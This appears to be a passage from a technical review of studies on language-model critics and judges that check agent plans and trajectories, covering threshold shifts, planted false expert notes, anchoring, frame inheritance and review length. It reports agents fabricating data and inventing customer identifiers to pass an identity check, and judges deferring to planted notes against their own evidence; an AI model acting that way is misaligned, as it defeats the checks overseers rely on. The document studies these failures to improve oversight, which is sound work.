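Challenging a critic's verdict is different from telling it to doubt the plan. Chang asked models whether pieces of causal reasoning were valid, then responded to every answer, right or wrong, by saying he suspected it was inaccurate and asking them to think again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed 75% of its correct verdicts, and its accuracy fell from 97% to 27%. GPT-5.2 was more selective, changing 65% of its wrong verdicts and 13% of its correct ones. Its accuracy still fell, from 88% to 84%, because far more of its initial verdicts were correct than wrong. Such a challenge can also turn a correct rejection into an approval, so it is a poor way to make a critic stricter.

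Hostile reviewers also have a mixed record. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a system in which agents try to refute reports of software vulnerabilities before anyone sends them to the developers. In one case, more than 80 agents, including reviewers explicitly told to attack the report, all wrongly agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that telling reviewers to be hostile doesn't guarantee even a higher catch rate. If every reviewer shares the same false belief about the code, telling some of them to disagree may not uncover it.

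### Telling the critic which faults to look for

The strongest evidence that instructions can improve detection comes from prompts that describe the possible faults. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a model judged chains of reasoning, some of which contained a contradiction, an invented fact or a missing step. When the prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, the model caught 31% of the missing steps. When the prompt described the types of error, the model caught 79%, with no increase in false rejections.

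A third prompt, which concentrated on missing steps, raised the catch rate for them to 90%, but it also raised the share of sound chains that the judge rejected from 20% to 50%. Discrimination on missing steps therefore fell from 0.59 to 0.40. The judge also became worse at detecting the other two types of error. Naming the possible faults seems to have helped the judge look for them, but pressing it to find one particular fault led it to report that fault in chains that didn't have it.

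The list of fault types in the citation study had no such clear benefit for most models. One likely reason is that a critic can look for a missing reasoning step in the text, but a model that doesn't know a paper can't verify its title, however well the prompt describes false titles. Checking a plan is more like judging reasoning if the prompt includes the rules and the starting state. For the six-action plan, a useful line would be: "The plan may fail because an action's precondition no longer holds, or because the final state misses part of the goal. Look for both."

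*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found a similar effect in reviews of scientific papers. It inserted errors into 30 real preprints and kept clean copies for comparison. Replacing a one-sentence prompt with a longer structured one raised error detection by more than 30 percentage points for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. False rejection rates varied with the prompt but stayed below 10% for most of the systems in the study. The longer prompt also led Claude Code to use its tools extensively, so part of the gain may have come from running calculations, which a critic that can only read could not do.

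In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models detected 12.1% of 145 known errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when the prompt emphasised verification. The increase may reflect better checking or just more objections. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) cites earlier pilot studies in which prompts to find specific errors worked better than requests for an overall review. Asking for faults may help simply because it makes clear that finding them is the task.

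### When a stricter critic is worth having

Shifting a critic's threshold can be useful even if the critic gets no better at checking plans. In the 2024 study by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 was lenient when judging its own Blocksworld plans, with a d′ of about 2.1, a c of 0.7 and a catch rate of 62%. If skeptical wording had moved c to zero and changed nothing else, GPT-4 would have caught about 85% of invalid plans and falsely rejected about 15% of valid ones, raising its discrimination from 0.59 to 0.71.

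Making a critic stricter can also be worthwhile when it gets no better at telling flawed plans from sound ones. In the example with d′ = 1, the critic with the lower threshold catches 34 more of every 100 flawed plans and rejects 34 more of every 100 sound ones. If half of all plans are flawed, the change is worthwhile whenever missing a flaw does more harm than rejecting a sound plan. If only 5% are flawed, there are 19 sound plans for every flawed one, so missing a flaw has to do more than 19 times as much harm. Deleting a customer database by mistake easily does that much more harm than an unnecessary five-minute review, but choosing a bad restaurant may not.

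Prompt wording is a clumsy way to set the threshold because its effect varies so much between models. A graded score with an adjustable cut-off would be more predictable, but many models' scores are too coarse. When Kim and colleagues looked for better cut-offs for eight models, seven gained almost nothing because their confidence scores took only a few distinct values. With such critics, a developer who wants more rejections may have to change the prompt or require several approvals before accepting a plan.

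Some critics are already too strict. In Chang's test, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the valid simple causal claims when asked about them neutrally. For example, it rejected the claim that striking a match had caused it to light, on the ground that oxygen and the absence of wind were also necessary. GPT-4o was also too strict in the plan-checking test by Ramani and colleagues. It already caught 97% of the invalid plans, so making it more skeptical could raise that by at most three percentage points and might lead it to reject many more sound plans.

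## Context that pushes the critic toward acceptance or rejection

Developers often send a critic other material along with the plan or trajectory, such as a colleague's comment, a score from an earlier round, or the author's assurance that everything is in order. Like instructions, this material can make the critic stricter or more lenient and change its verdict, even if it isn't reliable evidence of whether the work is correct.

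### A false note from an expert

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested how one sentence about an earlier review affects judges of agent runs. The judges could use tools to check the agent's work, for example by running code, querying databases or fetching web pages. The roughly 980 runs came from five datasets: database, file and web-search tasks from AJ-Bench, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The datasets' own checking programs supplied the correct verdicts.

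Each judge first assessed every run three times without a note, and Brown and colleagues took the majority verdict. They then added a note contradicting that verdict and had the judge assess the run three more times. If the judge had passed the run, they wrote that a domain expert had confidently found some requirements unmet. If it had failed the run, they wrote that the expert had found all of them met. The note was therefore true exactly when the judge's original verdict was wrong.

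| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy, no notes | Accuracy, false notes only | Accuracy, all notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% (287 of 747) | 65% (150 of 232) | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28% (196 of 691) | 42% (120 of 289) | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24% (169 of 707) | 46% (126 of 273) | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
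| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% (78 of 731) | 33% (81 of 247) | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

Opus 4.7 reversed 40% of its correct verdicts when given false notes, the highest average of the four models with the five datasets weighted equally. Rates in single datasets ranged from 3% for Sonnet on software bugs to 77% for Qwen on database tasks, where Qwen had only 47 correct verdicts before the notes. Some reversals are presumably ordinary variation between runs, which majority votes reduce but don't remove.

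All four judges were more likely to change a wrong verdict than a correct one, so they were not simply copying the note. Accuracy still fell for three of them because they had started with far more correct verdicts than wrong ones. Sonnet's resistance may be partly due to its having produced the runs in two of the datasets, including the software bugs that made up half the test. On the AJ-Bench runs, which came from a variety of models, false notes overturned 21% of its correct verdicts.

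A note from an unnamed reviewer who admitted to having only skimmed the run still overturned 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the expert's note.

### Claims, requests and sources

Brown and colleagues also varied the wording of the note. They gave Sonnet 4.6 a list of seven or nine kinds of fault and asked which ones each failed run contained. The notes named every fault on the list. Sonnet left some faults unmarked when it had no note, and the table shows how many of these it marked after reading one. The figures are comparable only within each group, because the basic wording differed between groups.

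| What varied | Version | Extra faults marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or request | An expert has found these faults in the run | 65% |
| | An expert has flagged these faults, which "should be verified" | 22% |
| Source of the claim | Domain expert | 80% |
| | No source | 62% |
| | Earlier language-model judge | 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |
| Position | System prompt | 77% |
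| | User message after the trajectory | 66% |
| | Assistant message after the trajectory | 43% |

There was no answer key for the individual faults, so some of the extra marks may be correct. A judge asked to look for a particular fault may well find it. But the claim and the request named the same faults, so the gap between 65% and 22% comes from asserting that the faults were there. To make a critic skeptical, it is therefore safer to ask it to look for certain faults than to tell it that the plan has one.

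On the simple question of whether the agent had succeeded, false claims of failure did more harm than false claims of success in four of the five datasets:

| Dataset | Correct passes overturned by a claim of failure | Correct fails overturned by a claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 61% | 34% |
| Web search | 53% | 14% |
| File tasks | 50% | 18% |
| Command-line tasks | 28% | 5% |
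| Software bugs | 21% | 36% |

Brown and colleagues suggest that the software bugs are an exception because those trajectories often include passing tests from the agent. Such tests make a judge harder to persuade that a good run failed and easier to persuade that a bad one succeeded.

### How the judges went wrong

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful reversals into three kinds. The most common was over-trust, where the judge does the right checks, reaches the right conclusion and then sides with the note anyway. In one run, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted the 200 rows and confirmed the required fields both with and without the note. It passed the run with a confidence of 0.99 when it had no note. When given the note, it wrote that the evidence pointed strongly to success, but added "I defer to the expert's judgment" and failed the run.

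In a hallucination, the judge invents support for the note. One agent had correctly sorted nine files into folders by size. The judge confirmed this, then objected that the agent had left the real folder untouched, wrongly claiming that the folder it was supposed to sort was a backup.

Under-investigation means that the judge stops checking at the first sign that the note is right. In one case, an agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but built its own tables with 12 made-up employees. Without a note, the judge queried the original tables and rated the task 25% complete. After a note that the work was complete, it made 11 tool calls instead of 30, never queried the original tables, and rated the task 95% complete.

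Three people independently classified 97 reversals and attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. A panel of language models classified a larger set. It attributed at least two thirds of the reversals by the two Claude judges to over-trust, and found a more even mix of causes for those by the open-weight models. The panel was too quick to label reversals as hallucinations. It gave that label to 26 of the 97 reversals that people had also classified, while the people gave it to 9.

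The Claude judges reversed their verdicts in response to false notes more often when they checked for longer. The longer checking didn't necessarily cause the reversals, since ambiguous runs may both take longer to check and leave more room for doubt. The open-weight judges reversed their verdicts less often when they checked for longer.

### What carries over to critics without tools

Brown and colleagues had no comparison group of judges without tools, so their percentages don't apply to a critic that only reads a plan or a log. The three kinds of failure could still occur. A critic can work out that all six steps of a Blocksworld plan are possible, then defer to a note and reject the plan anyway. It can invent a missing precondition, or stop tracking the state after step 3. It also has less evidence to weigh against the note, so it might be easier to sway.

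Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested judges that had no tools. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also included an attempt number and an earlier score, chosen at random from below 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. The pass rate fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and by 14 for GPT-4.1, but did not clearly change for two of the Llama models. The effect on scores was weakest for code review, at about 0.05 points compared with roughly 0.3 for the other tasks. Code review is the closest of these tasks to checking a plan, but it had only five texts.

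In a second test, GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three compliance categories. On 219 messages with human labels, adding a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%.

Warnings to the judge had mixed results. An instruction to disregard the earlier label removed the average loss of accuracy on the marketing messages. In a separate scoring test on one text, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a similar warning did not reduce the effect of the earlier score, and that asking for step-by-step analysis increased it. A one-line warning worked better in Brown and colleagues' test, though its wording anticipated exactly the kind of note being tested. With the warning, false notes overturned 5% of Sonnet's correct verdicts instead of 18%, but true notes also corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts instead of 30%. Leaving out the earlier verdict is simpler and doesn't depend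 on the model following a warning.

### The author's account of its own checks

Agents often include an account of how carefully they worked with their answers. The restaurant study by Chen and colleagues showed that such assurances can lead a critic to make more false rejections, though one might expect them to make it too trusting.

The accounts came from templates and did not record any real work. The shortest was a four-step summary. A longer one went through the user's requirements one by one, and the fullest added that the assistant had re-examined and confirmed a particular requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, it broke this requirement.

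The evidence consisted of customer reviews, which at first did not name the restaurant they described. A model might read that dinner was overpriced without knowing where. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the restaurant's name on each review. The table shows how often three open-weight models rejected correct recommendations:

| Model | Unlabelled reviews: no account → fullest account | Labelled reviews: no account → fullest account |
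|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

Labelling the reviews greatly reduced false rejections, but longer accounts still increased them. Two Claude Opus models changed much less. Their false rejection rates on unlabelled reviews rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, but these increases were not distinguishable from chance.

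The models' stated reasons help explain the pattern. When the reviews were unlabelled, the model said in about 60% of false rejections that it was hard to tell which restaurant a review described. The models stopped giving this reason once the reviews had names. In about half of the remaining false rejections, the model faulted the recommendation because no review confirmed some requirement, treating missing proof as evidence of a fault. A long account may make this more likely because it contains more statements that the critic tries and fails to confirm.

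Length alone doesn't explain the effect, since false rejections stopped rising between the two longest accounts. The study also can't show whether a confident account would make the critic miss a subtle error, because the review that exposed each bad recommendation was always in the prompt.

An author's claim of success made these models stricter, whereas an expert's made Brown's judges more lenient. This may be because critics give more weight to an outside expert than to the author under review. But the tasks, models and prompts also differed, so the effect of such a claim is hard to predict without testing it on the specific critic.

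### An earlier repair in the same conversation

A critic that handles several items in one conversation still has the earlier ones in its context. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) tested how this affects three open-weight models judging step-by-step solutions to maths problems. Some judgements followed a finished check and repair of a different solution, while others followed an unrelated exchange of similar length as a control.

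| Model | False rejection rate, empty context | Change after a repair, compared with the unrelated exchange | Catch rate, empty context → after a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 18.5% | −4.0 points | 90.8% → 90.5% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 23.2% | −3.6 points | 90.1% → 88.5% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 69.1% | −8.8 points | 96.9% → 95.7% |

False rejections fell with all five prompt wordings on all three models. The criterion c moved toward acceptance every time, while d′ showed no reliable change, so the models became more lenient without clearly getting better at telling right from wrong. A small gain in d′ is still possible because the test was only half as sensitive to d′ as to c.

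The leniency happened to help because it mostly removed mistaken objections. One of the researchers examined 50 of Ministral's false rejections and found that 41 were plainly mistaken. The same leniency would not help a critic that already approves too much.

Ministral's false rejection rate fell by a further 4 to 6 points when the earlier solution had contained a real error, although one might expect a model that has just found an error to reject more often. Mazaheri and Mazaheri could not identify a single cause that fitted all three models.

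The effect persisted when the two Qwen models could reason at length, but it shrank to just over one point because they made far fewer false rejections to begin with. The effect is also not universal. The researchers had excluded two Gemma models whose verdicts barely responded to changes in framing, and one of these rejected slightly more correct solutions after a repair. Since the direction of a critic's drift is unpredictable, the safe choice is to start a new conversation for each item.

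### Checking the work against the author's framing

Some of the context that sways a critic comes from the work it is reviewing. A plan or trajectory usually contains its author's interpretation of the task, and a critic that adopts this interpretation will tend to approve whatever follows from it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. One model wrote an answer, the same model acted as critic, and a weaker model gave the final verdict. The published counts give these error rates for the critics:

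| Critic | Task | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | puzzles | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | programming | 73% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | programming | 63% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | puzzles | 49% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | programming | 47% | 4% |

These critics rarely rejected correct answers, but two of them approved more than half of the wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues attribute most of the wrong approvals to "frame inheritance", in which the critic accepts the author's rule, way of dividing up the problem or expected result, and checks the answer against that instead of the task. A language model that reviewed the transcripts found this in 85% to 100% of the critics' wrong approvals. No person checked its labels, so the exact share is uncertain.

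The weaker judges made the same mistake. In one puzzle, the author explained that the output consisted of four copies of the input, two of them mirrored. The judge compared the answer with this description row by row and approved it, although 165 cells were wrong. The description did not fit the third worked example, but the judge never checked it against that example. When the judge could also read a critic's objection, it went back to all five examples and rejected the answer.

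The flawed plan for the Sussman anomaly could mislead a critic in the same way if its author added that it works because A ends up on B and B on C. A critic that judged the plan by this explanation would check only the final positions and miss the impossible step.

A model giving the final verdict can also rely on another critic's opinion instead of checking for itself. Among the correct verdicts that the reviewing model examined, GPT-OSS 20B did some checking of its own in 82% when it had read only the author's case, but in 31% when it had also read a critic's arguments. The three strongest judges did some checking in at least 88% of their correct verdicts, with or without the critic's arguments.

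### What to show the critic

These findings suggest some rules for assembling the critic's input:

- Give the task in the user's own words, along with any rules and the starting state. The author's restatement of the task is part of the work under review.
- Keep each piece of evidence with its source. In a trajectory, every tool output should stay next to the call that produced it, with the file name or record number. A line such as "status: ok" proves little if the critic can't tell what succeeded.
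- Leave out earlier verdicts, scores, attempt numbers and reviewers' conclusions. If a reviewer noticed something specific, turn it into a neutral question, such as whether the refund matches the authorised amount, and ask the same question about every run.
- Remove the author's assurances about its own care when they are separate from the work. If the critic has to judge the agent's final reply, the reply must stay in, but the prompt can identify it as a set of claims to check against the record.
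- Have the critic list the requirements from the task alone, before it sees the author's reasoning, and then check the work against that list. This is a reasonable precaution against adopting the author's framing, but it has little direct evidence behind it. A checklist that made Brown's judges work out the requirements and cite evidence for each one lowered the share of correct verdicts that false notes overturned only from 18% to 16%.
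- Start a new conversation for each item.

A developer can test extra material in the critic's context by having the critic judge the same items with and without it. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses this design to check whether seeing other agents' responses changes a judge's verdict on a fixed answer. For a critic of plans, the items should include flawed plans and matching plans without the flaws. The material is worth keeping if it raises the catch rate more than the false-rejection rate.

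## Reviewing actions before they are executed

A critic that reviews an agent's actions before they run can stop a refund or deletion that nobody could undo. The developer has to decide whether the critic reviews the next action, the next few, or the whole plan at once.

The flawed plan for the Sussman anomaly shows the trade-off between checking actions one at a time and checking the whole plan. A critic that checks only whether each action is possible when it comes up should approve the first four and stop the fifth, which picks up B from under A. By then A is already on B, and the agent has to take it off again. A critic that reads the whole plan can reject it before anything moves, which matters much more if the fourth action is hard to undo, such as a payment. But this critic has to predict the result of every action, and outside toy problems it often can't.

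### Testing five review lengths

The online-shop experiment by Han and colleagues mainly measured how review length affects a critic. Each flawed set of actions differed from a sound one in a single action. The experiment also covered AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent controls through code. The wrong actions used real order, product and customer numbers, and a trial run confirmed that the environment would accept them. Of the 200 flawed shop items, 40 touched another customer's data, 100 got a detail wrong and 60 made a change the customer hadn't requested.

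The critic judged the items at lengths of one, two, three, five and eight actions. The action that differed always came last. At length one, all earlier actions had already run, and the critic could see their results. At length eight, the prompt presented the seven preceding actions as not yet executed, so their results were missing. As the length increased, the critic therefore had to judge more actions with less evidence.

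Han and colleagues pre-registered their main analysis before collecting any verdicts. They would count a difference between short and long reviews as a rise or a fall if it was more than 10 percentage points and clearly distinguishable from zero. They also committed to reporting false rejections alongside every catch rate.

The table shows the catch rate, the false rejection rate and, in brackets, the discrimination of three of the six critics on the shop items:

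| Actions read | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% / 41.9% (0.35) | 95.5% / 9.7% (0.86) | 98.5% / 3.2% (0.95) |
| 2 | 79.5% / 19.4% (0.60) | 100% / 29.0% (0.71) | 100% / 19.4% (0.81) |
| 3 | 89.5% / 54.8% (0.35) | 99.0% / 54.8% (0.44) | 100% / 32.3% (0.68) |
| 5 | 91.5% / 80.6% (0.11) | 99.5% / 90.3% (0.09) | 100% / 74.2% (0.26) |
| 8 | 97.0% / 93.5% (0.03) | 100% / 100% (0.00) | 100% / 100% (0.00) |

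All six critics did best with one or two actions, in both the shop and AppWorld. Scores fell less in AppWorld as the number of actions grew, with Opus going from 0.66 for one action to 0.29 for eight. But even with one action, each critic rejected at least 31% of the sound items in AppWorld, and all except Llama were stricter there than in the shop.

A stricter threshold explains only part of this. When Han and colleagues asked for a probability of error instead of a verdict, the area under the ROC curve for the shop items fell from 0.99 at two actions to 0.79 at eight for Opus, and from 0.81 to 0.61 for Llama, so the critics had become worse at telling flawed actions from sound ones. In AppWorld, the area barely changed for most critics over the same range, which suggests that mainly the threshold had shifted. Using other tasks to choose a new threshold brought Opus back to about 0.59 at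 eight actions.

Letting the critic reason more did not prevent its score from falling when it read eight actions instead of one. Qwen3 32B scored 0.73 on single shop actions with reasoning on and 0.52 with it off. When it read eight actions, it scored about 0.03 in both modes.

### Why naming a fault didn't help

The critic was instructed to name a specific fault for every rejection and not to treat a missing result as evidence of error. Llama still objected to one sound exchange, and its objection changed with the number of actions it read. When it read two, it falsely claimed that the customer hadn't asked to exchange that product. When it read five, the fault it named was that nobody had looked up the order yet, although, according to the prompt, none of the five actions had run. Llama made this pair of objections to nine of the 31 sound shop items, inventing a mismatch in the short review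 and citing missing evidence in the long one.

Han and colleagues tested this explanation by giving Llama the results that the longer reviews had withheld. They also tried meaningless filler of the same length, and results guessed by a smaller model, Qwen2.5 14B. With eight shop actions to read, Llama did as follows:

| Shown for the first seven actions | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination |
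|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.03 |
| Filler | 98.5% | 90.3% | 0.08 |
| Guessed results | 98.5% | 90.3% | 0.08 |
| Real results | 78.0% | 29.0% | 0.49 |

The real results removed most of the false rejections but also lowered the catch rate, because many of the earlier catches had come from rejecting nearly everything. Guessed results were no better than filler at this length, since only 6.5% of the guessed values matched the real ones. They helped in reviews of five actions, where 27% matched.

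Missing results were a smaller part of the problem in AppWorld, where supplying them lowered the false rejection rate at eight actions only from 81.5% to 62.5%. Nearly half of the AppWorld results were empty, so there was less to restore, but Han and colleagues could not explain the rest of the rise in false rejections.

This helps reconcile the study with GPT-5's near-perfect verdicts on whole Blocksworld plans. In Blocksworld, a critic can use the rules to work out the state after each action, but it has no rules for working out what an order lookup will return. Whether the critic can predict an action's result probably matters more than how many actions it reads.

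### Plans that an agent really wrote

Han and colleagues made the longer reviews by hiding the results in completed plans, so some actions used information that an agent could not yet have had. In the sound eight-action shop items, about 41% of the identifiers in the earlier actions appeared only in hidden results. A cautious critic has some reason to question an order number with no visible source. But these identifiers don't explain the whole effect. Among the 12 sound items without them, Llama rejected one when it read two actions and 11 when it read eight.

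Han and colleagues also tested Llama on plans from a working agent. They collected plans that Qwen2.5 14B had drafted for the shop and kept those that matched the correct plan. Llama rejected 9% of these when it read one action, 22% with two and 29% with three. The rate then levelled off at 28% for both five and eight actions, far below the 93.5% in the main test. The near-total rejection of long plans in the main test therefore seems to result from how that test was constructed. There were no matching flawed drafts, so it remains unknown how well the critic can tell correct plans from flawed ones when a working agent wrote them.

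Shorter reviews also mean more reviews, and each is another chance to reject sound work. Opus wrongly rejected 3.2% of single actions. If those errors were independent, only about 77% of sound eight-action tasks would get through eight separate reviews. Han and colleagues made a similar projection for Llama, allowing for the tendency of errors to cluster within a task:

| Actions per review | Sound test plans fully approved | Agent's own sound drafts fully approved |
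|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 68% |
| 2 | 56% | 52% |
| 8 | 6.5% | 72% |

On the agent's own drafts, reviewing all eight actions at once would let slightly more sound tasks through than reviewing each one separately. This projection does not cover how many flawed drafts would also get through.

### Flaws in the middle of a plan

The catch rates for long reviews are probably too favourable because the flaw always came last in the main test. Han and colleagues also put flaws in the fourth of eight shop actions. Llama caught 88% of these, but Qwen2.5 14B caught only 24%, compared with all of those in the last action. Qwen could miss these flaws even though it rejected every sound eight-action item, because the critic's answer was the number of leading actions that were safe to run. It could therefore approve a flawed fourth action and object to a later one.

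Judging each action separately also allows a compromise in which the agent runs only the actions before the first objection and then plans again. Han and colleagues calculated the effect from Llama's verdicts on individual actions. For groups of eight sound actions, this rule would run 52% of the actions, whereas requiring approval of the whole group would run 6.5%. Under either rule, 1.5% of the flawed final actions would run. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the critic also seldom approved the final action of a sound plan, and a blocked action would normally be reviewed again.

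The best argument for long reviews is that some flaws only show when the critic sees several actions together. For example, two transfers might each be acceptable but together overdraw an account. Han and colleagues tried to test this with pairs of wrong actions in which the first was harmless on its own. But in all 100 pairs the second action was harmful by itself, and the critics caught every one without needing to see the first. The experiment therefore did not show whether longer reviews help with flaws that are spread over several actions.

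Reviewing several actions together uses fewer tokens per action. Each review needs an estimated 655 tokens plus 135 for each action it covers, which comes to 790 tokens per action for single reviews, 463 for pairs and 217 for groups of eight.

Developers can sensibly start by ending each review where the next action depends on a result that hasn't arrived yet. An irreversible action should get its own review just before it runs, when the critic can see all earlier results. Reviewing the whole plan beforehand can still help find conflicting actions, provided the critic doesn't treat unknown results as faults. The best length to review at once varied between critics even on the same task, so developers should compare a few lengths on flawed and sound plans from their agent.

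### A critic with the same history as the agent

Reviewing one action at a time does not guarantee success. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues added a critic to agents working on 50 planning tasks, 40 solvable and 10 unsolvable. The tasks involved stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms, delivering packages, assigning work to servers and managing hospital beds. A hidden formal model checked every action, and an impossible one ended the run immediately. The agents could look up the rules and the current state at any time.

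The critic was a separate call to the same model. It read the agent's history and each proposed action, then approved it or sent it back with a reason. It had no tools, so it couldn't look up the state for itself. Every proposal, approved or not, used up part of a limited number of calls. Four models took part: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Their combined results were:

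| | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks solved | 37 of 160 | 31 of 160 |
| Solvable runs ended by an impossible action | 67% | 66% |
| Solvable runs that used up their calls | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| Unsolvable tasks recognised | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Average tokens per run | 25,600 | 45,100 |

The critic clearly rejected some proposals, since many more runs used up their calls, but runs ended in impossible actions about as often as before. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues don't report how many of the rejections were correct, so we can't calculate how well the critic told good proposals from bad ones. They attribute its failure to the fact that it had the same history as the agent and couldn't query the state.

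The failure on unsolvable tasks is less surprising. The critic was prompted to judge whether the proposed move was safe and valid, and a move can be both even if no sequence of moves will reach the goal. Similarly, in Huang and colleagues' validation tests, models that were good at finding impossible steps were poor at judging what could never happen.

The critic might also have done better with the same history but a better prompt. Most of the prompt it was given explained when to allow the agent to repeat a failed action, and there were no instructions to list the preconditions or write out the state. Such instructions made a large difference in the Blocksworld experiments by Bohnet and colleagues.

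The result has other limitations. None of the four models was trained to reason at length, and all are now old. Each ran only once on each task. With 40 solvable tasks per model, a difference in success rate had to reach 22.5 percentage points to remain significant after the study's statistical correction, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

### How one wrong belief passes both

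One of the server tasks shows how a critic can approve the agent's mistake. Server 1 is handling job 1, server 2 is handling job 2, and job 3 is waiting. The goal is to have all three jobs on server 1, with server 2 switched off. A server can only be switched off when it has no jobs.

Suppose the agent assigns job 3 to server 1 and notes, "All the work is now on server 1." It then proposes to switch off server 2. The critic correctly recalls that server 2 must have no jobs before it is switched off, and checks the history for its load. The most recent statement there is the agent's note, so the critic assumes the load is zero and approves. Job 2 is still on server 2, so the action fails even though the agent and the critic both applied the correct rule.

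A more careful critic could have caught this from the same history. Server 2 started with one job, and no later action removed it, so its load must still be one. It therefore helps to make the critic derive the state from the recorded actions and results instead of the agent's notes.

Now suppose the agent does move job 2 and checks that server 2 is empty, but another program then sends a new job there. The load is still zero according to the history, so the critic reaches the wrong verdict even if its reasoning is flawless. Only checking the server again can reveal the new job, and that is an external check. In the experiment, where nothing else could change the state, agents with a critic made such a check before only 6.7% of their actions. A developer can require one before every irreversible action so that the critic has a recent result to read.

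### When the critic does object

A critic with explicit rules can intervene often without helping the agent succeed. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had one model plan, act and review its own actions in simulated airline and shop services. Their strictest version gave the reviewer the service's policy rules, such as verifying a customer's identity. The reviewer intervened in up to 94% of runs, but in most settings fewer than 5% of runs completed the task without breaking a rule. After an intervention, the agent completed the task in at most 21% of runs, and almost never in the harder shop tasks. The models often invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check. The system also let an action through after three failed attempts at approval, so a correct objection didn't always prevent the violation.

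Sah and colleagues tested only two fairly small models, GPT-OSS 20B and GLM-4 9B, and stronger agents may recover better. However, *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) estimates that even perfect predictions of failure would raise success by at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because interrupting a run can cause it to fail as well as rescue it.

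A program can catch some invalid actions without a language model. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built one that checks shell commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of valid ones. The checks on syntax and on whether the named program exists caught half of all the errors. Every false rejection came from checking command options against incomplete help texts. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues likewise recommend using a sound validator, where one exists, to block impossible actions. The critic can then check what the validator can't, such as whether a valid command deletes the folder the user meant.

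## Judging completed agent trajectories

A critic of a finished run does not have to predict what each action will do, because the log records the results. False rejections fell sharply when Han and colleagues restored such results to long reviews of shop actions. But the critic also has to decide whether the whole task succeeded, and the log may not show this.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that completed its task of adding songs to a playing queue but never opened the queue, so no screenshot showed that the task was done. Another agent typed a note with the right file name and text but never saved it, so the file did not exist even though the last screen looked finished.

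The agent's closing message adds another problem. It usually claims that the task is done, and a judge may treat the claim as evidence.

### Expert labels on web agents' runs

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with human experts. The dataset contains 1,302 runs by four language-model agents on five sets of web tasks, ranging from online shopping to office software. Six researchers who study web agents labelled the runs for success, unintended side effects and pointless repetition. When two of them labelled the same run, they agreed 89.3% of the time on whether it had succeeded.

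Most of the judges received the goal, the agent's actions and stated reasoning, and either a screenshot of the final page or its accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's contents. The judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

The published scores treat success as the positive result. Precision here is the share of approved runs that really succeeded, not the share of rejections that are correct. Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge approved, so the false rejection rate is 100% minus recall. Since 295 of the 1,106 test runs succeeded, the catch rates can be worked out too. The first three judges in the table read the text outline:

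| Judge | Precision | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 87% | 17% | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 87% | 18% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 82% | 10% | 0.72 |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge design | 52.5% | 73% | 18% | 0.55 |
| The task sets' own rule-based checkers | 83.8% | 96% | 44% | 0.52 |

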